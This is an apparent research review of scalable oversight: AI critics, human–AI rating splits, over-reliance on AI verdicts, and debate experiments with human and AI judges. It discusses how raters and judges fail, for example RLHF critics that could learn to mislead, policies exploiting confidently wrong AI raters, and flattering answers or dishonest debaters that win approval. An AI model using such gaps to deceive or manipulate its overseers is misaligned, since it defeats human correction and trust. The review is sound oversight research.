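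The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer false ones. Jain and colleagues summarise this as the team outperforming individual people but not the AI alone. That is fair for the number of bugs found, but it leaves out that the contractors rejected false alarms, which matters in training because a false alarm penalises good code. The contractors added little to the search, so the team will probably also miss a bug that the critic misses.

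McAleese and colleagues trained their critics with RLHF, so the critics, like any policy, could learn to mislead the people who rated them.

### Dividing the work by confidence

The study by Jain and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of the other two forms of help. Their AI rater, a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the majority verdict as its rating and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024.

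In the first wave, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several of them was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater.

The researchers then let people decide only the 280 sentences on which the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less. On these, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts here and the AI verdicts elsewhere raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. If people take over a share *s* of the items, the gain is

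*s*(*h* − *a*),

where *h* and *a* are human and AI accuracy on that share. Here, this is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points.

The method worked because the AI rater's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were difficult for the AI. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which somewhat inflates it, but the method also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%.

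However, using the AI rater's confidence to choose which sentences people rate still misses some errors. The reported accuracies imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors. Only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people rated, and the other 125 or so were in sentences that no person saw. Even infallible human raters could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. A policy in training would make this worse, since it would gain most from false sentences that the AI rater confidently accepts.

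### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI rater could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. The AI rater was less accurate than people on these sentences, but its searches might still have turned up something useful.

The researchers assigned participants to ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, while the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences.

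| Percentage correct, individual raters | All 280 sentences | AI rater right | AI rater wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

The last figure can be calculated from the other two in its row and the AI rater's 60.5% accuracy. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI rater was right, but worse than chance when it was wrong.

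This is *over-reliance*, which means following an AI assistant's advice when the advice is wrong and the judge would have done better alone. Average accuracy can hide it. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers, one of the study's lead authors, described a case in which an assistant improves overall accuracy but makes raters worse on the items it gets wrong. Those items matter most for oversight, because the human is there to catch the AI's errors.

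Over-reliance was statistically significant whenever people saw a verdict together with the AI's reasoning or its confidence. It fell just short of significance when they saw only a verdict, which is weak evidence that verdicts alone are safe. The researchers had warned participants in several places that the output could be misleading. When the display included the AI's confidence, it showed low confidence on these sentences, yet people still followed the verdicts too often. In a separate test, offering raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right did not reduce over-reliance either.

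This is probably because a verdict with an argument gives the rater a finished answer. She can check it, but agreeing is much less work, and the argument gives her a reason to stop. A list of quotations doesn't give an answer, so she has to draw her own conclusion. The quotations also help when the AI assistant has misread them. Suppose a sentence says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the assistant finds a page saying that construction finished in 1932 and the bridge opened a year later. If the assistant misses the difference and marks the sentence as accurate, its explanation will mislead the rater, but she can still see from the quotation that the bridge opened in 1933.

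Jain and colleagues similarly think that evidence without conclusions makes people engage with the material. They measured accuracy, not reasoning, but their account fits the finding that raters who saw evidence spent much longer on each sentence than raters without help. Evidence therefore helps people who lack knowledge, but it slows them down. The evidence also has to be selected, because raw search results alone took people the longest and made no significant difference to accuracy. Showing people two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, also made no significant difference to accuracy. It did not help them when the AI's own verdict was right or mislead them when it was wrong.

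The overall gain from evidence is not firmly established. Evidence was the only one of nine forms of help that did significantly better than no help (*p* = 0.023), and one such result by chance in nine comparisons would not be very surprising. The finding of over-reliance is better supported, with *p*-values below 0.001 for the groups that saw both reasoning and verdicts.

### Practice changes what helps

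To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 75.1%, and the majority vote reached 84.5%. Combining these votes with the AI rater's confident verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the study's best result.

But this time the researchers had admitted people from the earlier experiments, and their practice at the task may have improved the scores. In a third wave, about 470 people from the same pool took part in each condition. The unaided raters scored 82.7% on all the sentences and 74.1% on the 280 difficult ones, where the unaided group in the second wave had scored 67.3%. Practised raters without help were therefore almost as accurate as the people who had helped to produce the 91.3%. Some of the improvement may also reflect which people chose to come back.

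Evidence no longer made a significant difference in this wave. Combining the AI rater with human votes gave an accuracy of 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. Showing people the AI rater's whole output, including verdicts and confidence, now reduced their individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A simple model shows why the same advice can become more harmful as people improve. Suppose a rater copies the AI's verdict on a fraction *q* of the sentences, without regard to whether it is right. Her accuracy changes by

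*q*(*a* − *h*).

With *a* at 60.5%, a rater who copies 30% of the verdicts loses about 2 percentage points of accuracy if she would have scored 67.3% alone, and about 4 if she would have scored 74.1%. Real raters copy more selectively and learn something from the evidence. But better raters lose more each time they defer to a worse source.

The researchers didn't update the AI rater between waves, but developers would normally replace it with a better one. Developers would then have to retest which sentences to give people and what to show them, because both depend on how people compare with the AI rater at the time.

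### When the assistant is usually right

Jain and colleagues gave people only items that people judged more accurately than the AI did. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested the more common situation in which the AI is usually right and the human knows this. Their questions had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people speak. In both studies the model was right on exactly 75% of the questions, so a participant who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%.

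In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They guessed, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and were told that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check its answer. Separately, ten people did the research without AI help.

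| Condition | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| *First study* | |
| Before the conversation | 55 |
| After the conversation | 69 |
| After the conversation, with arguments for both answers | 73 |
| *Second study* | |
| Research without AI (ten people) | 73 |
| AI answer, then research | 74 |
| AI answer and suggested questions, then research | 73 |
| *Accepting the model's answer every time* | 75 |

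None of the groups did better than simple deference. In the first study, reading both arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, though it helped people on questions the model got wrong. People who correctly rejected the model's answer had often noticed the model contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that this tactic would fail against a model that is wrong without contradicting itself, or that deceives competently.

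In the second study, research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers offered later recruits a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect. The peer-reviewed version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), includes participants' explanations. Several had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and counted this in the AI's favour. One leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

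Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some increase in confidence is reasonable. If a source is right three times out of four and 20 minutes of honest searching turns up no objection to its answer, that answer is somewhat more likely to be right than it was before the search. A rational person would also become more confident in some wrong answers this way, and participants did move less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. The stronger evidence of a problem is that, after all this research, participants were no more accurate than someone who had accepted every answer unread.

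The suggested questions were not very useful. Domain experts reviewed those written for the 12 questions the model had answered wrongly, and judged only 39% likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A model that can't identify its own mistake may also be bad at suggesting what to check. In the first wave of recruitment, participants who received the suggested questions did slightly worse than those who did not, but this difference disappeared in the second wave.

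The ten people without AI had the same average score as the others but varied far more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that seeing the answer pulls both good and bad researchers towards the AI's accuracy. That would also make voting less useful, because people would share the AI's mistakes.

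These results also suggest a less hopeful reading of the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chat assistant beat both the assistant and people alone. Recchia and colleagues analysed the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants who ended up right had taken fewer turns on average than those who ended up wrong (4.5 against 5.6), and participants did best when they didn't consult the model at all. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This strategy beats either party alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it requires no ability to spot the model's errors, and its advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person does. The transcripts can't confirm this explanation, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. On the questions about long stories, the number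 of turns made no difference.

The same tendency appears in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Teams also tended to lose accuracy on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and gain quality when they created content. Judging an AI's output is a decision, and in a growing number of cases the AI is better at it than people are.

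Dividing the work by confidence is a way around this, since it is meant to find the items on which people still outperform the AI. This division was essential in the DeepMind study, because when people rated every sentence, they did not match the AI rater even with help.

### Whether people will keep a useful share

How many such items will remain depends on how quickly each side improves. Suppose an AI rater's chance of being right varies evenly across questions, from some minimum *m* up to 100%, and the rater always knows this chance. People are right on 70% of questions of every kind. The best rule gives them the questions on which the AI's chance is below 70%. Their share is then

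(0.7 − *m*) / (1 − *m*),

and their contribution to overall accuracy is

(0.7 − *m*)² / (2(1 − *m*)).

| AI's minimum chance of being right | AI alone | Share given to people | AI and people combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% | 40% | 79.0% |
| 60% | 80.0% | 25% | 81.3% |
| 65% | 82.5% | 14% | 82.9% |
| 70% | 85.0% | 0% | 85.0% |

The human raters are as good in the last row as in the first, but by the last row they have no questions left to rate. Their contribution shrinks faster than their share of the questions, because they are only slightly better than the AI on the questions they still rate. In the third row, they rate one question in seven and add less than half a point.

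If a new version of the AI rater in the DeepMind study made half as many errors on the 280 difficult sentences, it would get about 80% of them right. Giving all of those sentences to unaided people would then reduce accuracy, because their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The later group of evidence-aided and partly practised raters, at 84.5%, would still be more accurate than the AI. People can therefore keep a share of the rating work for longer if training and assistance make them more accurate too.

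Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a result close to the bottom of the table. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 online participants on questions about general knowledge, long texts, factual accuracy and deception. On the 952 test items, the human majority was right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. The best way of combining them reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from zero.

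The human majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained up to 8.9 points. Almost none of that gain materialized, because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to where it needed help. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. That is worrying for oversight because developers would particularly want people to catch deception.

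Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on items where its confidence was lowest. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But the gain was 17.4 points on items the AI got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on items it got wrong. People had mostly adopted the AI's correct suggestions, so they added little to what it could do alone.

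The optimistic case depends on people being better at some kinds of question than others, whereas the illustration assumed they were equally good at all of them. Xu and colleagues found that people were better at noticing social manipulation and signs of familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. People can keep the kinds of question they remain much better at, however much the AI improves at others, provided that something other than the AI's confidence identifies those questions. Both studies used ordinary online participants, and experts might keep a larger share of the questions. But both also used AI raters weaker than the best now available.

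Rishub Jain, who worked on both studies, co-founded Sampura Research in 2026 to pursue this approach. The nonprofit expects people to have strengths that complement those of AI for many years. It first plans to combine people and AI models into better judges, and to compare them publicly with people alone and AI models alone. Jain and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, accept that AI may be the best evaluator of AI.

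Accuracy on a fixed set of questions may also understate what people contribute. Jain and colleagues suggest that a combined human-AI judge could be harder to hack, because a trick that works on an AI model may not work on a person. If so, a human who adds nothing to average accuracy could still be worth having during training. Neither study trained a policy against the combined judge, so this remains untested. Sending people only the items on which the AI rater is unsure would miss any trick it confidently accepts, so people would have to check some of its confident verdicts too.

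### Human authority over preferences

If the argument from values holds, people will always have a role in judging AI, whatever happens to the rest of their share of the work. Jain and colleagues make a strong version of this argument, claiming that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI on questions about human preferences.

When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented the work on an online forum, a commenter named Charlie objected that human answers don't give direct access to an underlying truth. People answer differently in different contexts, and someone has to interpret their answers before they can guide a decision. People may even contradict themselves, for example by giving one answer to a question and then endorsing a method for settling such questions that gives another, so the two responses can't both be accurate by definition.

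Bridgers, replying for Jain and colleagues, conceded that "accuracy" was misleading. Their claim was that people are the source of information about human values, even if it is hard to get it from them. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions for judging it, the action isn't in line with human values. She proposed improving those conditions with deliberation, people from different cultures, and AI help in working out what a stated value implies. For instance, to write a constitution for an AI, selected people could discuss a series of questions, and the AI could draft rules from their answers. They could then criticise the draft while the AI pointed out inconsistencies in their criticism.

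Charlie agreed about the source but disagreed about the remedy. He said that people's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how somebody frames the arguments, and that some people might regard their snap judgments as an important part of who they are. So there may be no single accurate answer that better conditions would reveal. He wanted AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. He added that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide about a proposal, and that the committee wouldn't need to meet if the prediction was accurate.

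Bridgers asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate. The concern seems reasonable, since somebody has to compare at least some predictions with real human decisions, and repeat the comparison as values change. But occasional checks are a much smaller role than rating outputs, and they also face the problem Charlie raised, that the committee's decision may depend on how somebody presents the proposal.

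Being the source of values also does not make a person a reliable judge in training. Her verdicts about her own preferences can be wrong, so judge hacking is possible even on those questions. A policy could win her approval with a flattering answer or by leaving out a drawback, and she might withdraw that approval once she learned more. But the training reward depends on the verdict she gives at the time.

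## Debates before human judges: what stronger debaters do to accuracy

A judge who hears only one adviser may approve an answer that she would reject if she knew what the adviser left out. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives an equally capable opponent a reason to tell her. Its promise depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) state in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

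### What the claim predicts

A debater defending a false answer has to rebut every objection the opponent might raise, and each reply adds another claim to defend. The opponent needs to find only one flaw, provided the judge can recognise it. If this makes a false answer easier to refute than to defend, extra skill should help the honest debater more than the dishonest one, and a fixed judge should become more accurate as both debaters improve.

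Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results from past games. Write *C* for a model's rating when it defends correct answers before a given judge, and *I* for its rating when it defends incorrect ones. If two copies of the model debate each other, the judge picks the correct answer with probability

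1 / (1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400)).

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Suppose *C* is 100 points above *I*, so the judge is right 64% of the time. If training adds 300 points to *C* and 200 to *I*, the same judge's accuracy rises to 76%. If it instead adds 200 to *C* and 300 to *I*, her accuracy falls to 50%, and a second round of the same training lowers it to 36%.

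Developers couldn't tell these cases apart by looking at the reward. When copies of one model debate each other, one wins whenever the other loses, so the model's average win rate stays at 50% whether the judge is getting better or worse.

The rival prediction is that debaters' skill at persuasion will outgrow the judge's ability to evaluate their arguments. Once an honest debater has shown the judge the decisive passage, becoming more skilled may help that debater little, but a dishonest debater can still improve, for instance by finding a misreading of the passage that the judge can't detect.

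Each prediction may be right for some judges. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell suggested that debate helps only judges above some minimum ability. Better debaters help a judge above that minimum but mislead a judge below it more often, because she can't tell a sound refutation from a bluff. This was mostly an educated guess, and they argued that only experiments with people could settle such questions.

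### Stories the judge has not read

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first experiments in two 2022 studies. People wrote arguments for a correct and an incorrect answer to questions from QuALITY, the collection of questions about long stories, for judges who had not read the full story. One argument for each side did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did a second turn of argument.

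Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Only the debaters could read the story. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

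Judges were right in 84% of the debates. In consultancy, where the adviser defended the correct answer half of the time, they were right in 74% of the sessions, even though these were longer. The mistakes suggest that greater skill might make judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which a better adviser would do more often.

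When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues conclude that skill raises accuracy in debate and lowers it in consultancy. But they compared only two levels of skill and introduced GPT-4 partway through data collection, so this is weak evidence for a trend.

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. They strengthened some by having them write several arguments and keep the one that a second model rated most persuasive. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, and the judge was more accurate. More persuasive consultants, however, made the same judge less accurate. The original claim predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from AI judges and from debaters strengthened by selecting among drafts,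 not by training.

In the main human experiment, 21 people judged debates by GPT-4 Turbo, which chose each argument from 16 drafts. They were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. People who can read the story score about 89% on questions of this kind, so judges who saw a debate did almost as well as readers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

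These are older results, and all the AI debaters were far weaker than current models. Khan and colleagues also note that the judge knew which quotations were genuine, which probably mattered more than skill. Without that, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the original would have had no way to tell.

### Questions on which judges already have opinions

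Unlike judges of fictional stories, judges in real oversight will often start with an opinion, which may be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Each session had three rounds and took about 11 minutes, and judges could ask questions.

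Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was under five points and not statistically significant, so most of the difference came from people with mainstream views.

Even with no opponent to reply, the consultants persuaded judges more often when they argued for the right answer. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one. Judges who began with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges who abandon half of their correct answers under pressure aren't much use as a source of reward.

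Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used much stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 human judgements across five experiments. The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. They balanced the groups so that roughly half of the judges held a false general belief about the topic. Each participant judged one three-round debate, with at most 100 words per turn.

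One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights, holding back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research, then dropped the idea as unworkable. One debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only weigh one assertion against the other.

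Debate raised the accuracy of 92 judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy left the accuracy of 80 other judges roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but made them much more confident.

The evidence that debate improved judges' accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it left them more accurate than chance. After debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, and guessing by coin toss would get at least that many right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. A fairer comparison separates the judges who started wrong from those who started right. The table does this for both studies, using only the mainstream judges from Rahman and colleagues, for whom debate had the larger advantage.

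| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In Carro and colleagues' study, debate corrected no more of the judges' mistakes than a single adviser did (consultancy), but far fewer judges gave up a correct answer. If the judges had all started at 50% accuracy, these rates would have brought them to about 62% after debate and 49% after consultancy. An opponent should have this effect if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The effect matters in training because a policy is rewarded for a lie only when the judge accepts it.

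Set side by side, the human studies seem at first to support the rival prediction, because the strongest debaters faced the least accurate judges.

| Study | Debaters | What the judge had to go on | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations marked as genuine | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations marked as genuine | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited sources, own beliefs | 70% |
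| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Assertions, own beliefs | 58% |

But the tasks changed along with the debaters. Accuracy was high where judges could trust the evidence and low where they couldn't check it, and this difference is enough to explain the order of the results even if skill had no effect. In the Elo formula, 88% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 350 points for the side arguing for the truth, and 57.6% to about 50. No study varied the debaters' skill over a wide range while keeping the human judges and the questions the same.

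All four studies also assigned the sides, so the dishonest debater or adviser lied because the rules required it. The AI debaters and advisers had no training in winning debates, and their developers had already trained them to be honest, which may have handicapped the lying side. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, since otherwise the two might have converged on the same position.

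### Combining several judges

Carro and colleagues also examined whether groups judge better than individuals. They took 216 people from three of the experiments and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, the best human result in the study.

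The two voting rules differed by only two groups out of 72. Voting did about as well as expected from independent judges. Across the three experiments, individuals were right 58.6% of the time after debate, and a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time. More confident judges were right more often, however. In a pooled sample of judges who had read debates, 74.0% of those with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% overall.

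Discussing the debate in small groups didn't make participants more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose by about five points. When a person discussed the question with two AI models, each defending one of the statements, accuracy rose slightly, but the gain was not significant.

AI panels did worse in discussion when all the members were copies of one model. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone member with a correct belief gave it up more often than a lone member with a false belief corrected it (26% against 18%). Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven drawn from five models, with a different persona for each member, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. But those panels varied both the models and the personas, so it is unclear which helped.

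### How large the gap between debater and judge can be

Individual AI judges mostly did not benefit from the same debates. When the models were given no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debater defending a falsehood could lower their accuracy more than its opponent could raise it. When the researchers instructed the models to start from a given belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly.

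Earlier work suggests that debate helps most when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and other tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave little benefit over asking the judge the question directly. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. A judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a much weaker one may be unable to use what they say.

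In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution, and another, the critic, wrote a reply agreeing or disagreeing, with reasons. They compared this with a consultancy in which the solver defended its solution and no critic replied. Their measure of quality gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

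Debate improved on consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic classified solutions better than the judge and the judge treated the critic's statement as a claim to check. In the successful pairings, the judge included its own derivation in nearly all of its correct verdicts. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, between two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony instead of working through the problem.

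As with the human judges, the main benefit was that judges accepted fewer falsehoods. In the three successful pairings, they endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing. This finding applies only to labelling. Rebuttals may still matter in training, where a rebuttal helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' later study.

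Elasky and colleagues warn that they tested only five pairings and that both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. As AI models improve, more critics will be better than human judges at recognising errors, which meets the first condition. But the second may become harder to meet, because more advanced claims take more knowledge and time to check. Raters who followed an AI's incorrect verdicts were already taking them on trust, even though they were judging only single sentences.

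This makes the idea of a minimum ability more concrete. A judge must be able to check the particular steps that the debaters put to her, and she may be able to do that in a dispute about a quotation but not in one about a proof. *Decomposition* is meant to keep those steps checkable for her, but it has difficulty with obfuscated arguments, where even the honest debater can't find the false step.

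### Persuasion without an opponent

Current models are very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, even though the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000.

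The researchers then gave the experts a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at important moments. Even with coaching, the experts could match the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly.

This makes the older debate experiments less reassuring in one respect. Michael and colleagues used competitive debaters as a stand-in for future AI systems, but current systems already out-persuade higher-ranked debaters than these. It also supports the rival prediction's premise that persuasive power can grow while the audience stays the same.

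These experiments don't show what happens when an equally capable opponent replies. They measured how far people's views moved, whereas a study of debate has to measure whether people ended up right. Only one side had the AI's speed and stock of information, which both sides have in a debate. Most debate experiments also limit the length of each turn, and a length limit helped the human experts catch up. Khan and colleagues found direct evidence that the two settings can produce different results. The same kind of optimisation made an AI judge less accurate with one adviser but more accurate with two debaters.

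An equally persuasive opponent might still not be enough. A debater with a false case can make ten claims in a turn, and an honest one with the same word limit may have room to answer only three of them properly. Equal persuasiveness cancels out only if answering a claim takes no more space than making it. That may often be true when debaters can use verified quotations, because a single line from the story can refute a long argument. But in a dispute about the design of a drug trial, explaining why one plausible sentence is wrong could easily take a page.

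### Debaters trained to win before people

None of these experiments had human judges assess debaters that had trained for many steps to win their verdicts. The closest study is from 2024, when Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a model to win debates against copies of itself and found that the judge became more accurate. But their judge was a language model, as were the judges in the other debate-training studies that Carro and colleagues list, including the one by Kenton and colleagues in which training without a critic made the judge unreliable.

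The difference matters because prompting probably understates how well a model can lie. Models trained for honesty have had more practice defending what is true. Rewarding them for winning from either side would remove this disadvantage, and the rating for false answers, *I*, might then rise faster than *C*. Khan and colleagues give the same explanation for why optimisation helped their dishonest consultants most. In their debates the honest side gained more, but choosing the best of several drafts is much weaker optimisation than thousands of training updates.

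One obstacle is the judging time required. A modest run of 500 steps with 64 debates per step would need 32,000 verdicts, or nearly 5,900 hours of judging at the 11 minutes per session that Rahman and colleagues recorded. A more practical design would train the debaters against a model that predicts human verdicts and test them on real people at intervals, as Wen and colleagues did with single answers before and after RLHF. The model would need access to the same quotations as the human judges, so that training could reward the debaters for being right.

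Fresh human judges would then decide debates from, say, ten stages of the training run, on questions with known answers and with the sides assigned. The researchers would train a consultant for just as long and test it on the same questions. They would need to report how often judges believed each side at each stage, because the debaters' win rate would stay at 50%. Sorting the judges by their accuracy at the first stage would also test Irving and Askell's suggestion of a minimum judging ability. If there is one, accuracy should rise over the run for the better judges and fall for the weaker ones.

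## Decomposition: leaving the human only small questions

The human judges in those debates did best when a dispute depended on a quotation they could trust. Decomposition is meant to reduce every dispute to something as easy to check, because a person who can't check a whole argument may still be able to check one step of it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a software project. Alice, the AI player who wrote the code, defends it, and Bob reviews it. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and arrives at the right value. Bob disputes one step of the trace, where the code calls a library function. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version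 from the documented one. The judge now only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to read the code.

The claims in such a debate form a tree, with "This code works" at the top and the leaf questions at the bottom. If Bob always picks a branch that contains a real error, the leaf question he reaches will expose an error.

### How a short debate can settle a long computation

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) use prime counting in *AI safety via debate* to show how far decomposition can go. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob disputes the count for one half. She then splits that count in the same way, and so on.

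| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | Upper |
| 32–63 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | Upper |
| 48–63 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | Lower |
| 48–55 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | Lower |
| 48–51 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | Upper |
| 50–51 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | Upper |

Alice's numbers add up in every row, but they include a number wrongly counted as prime, and six splits narrow it down to 51. The judge checks the additions and then checks 51, which is 3 × 17. Each extra split doubles the range a debate can cover, so 30 splits are enough for about a billion numbers.

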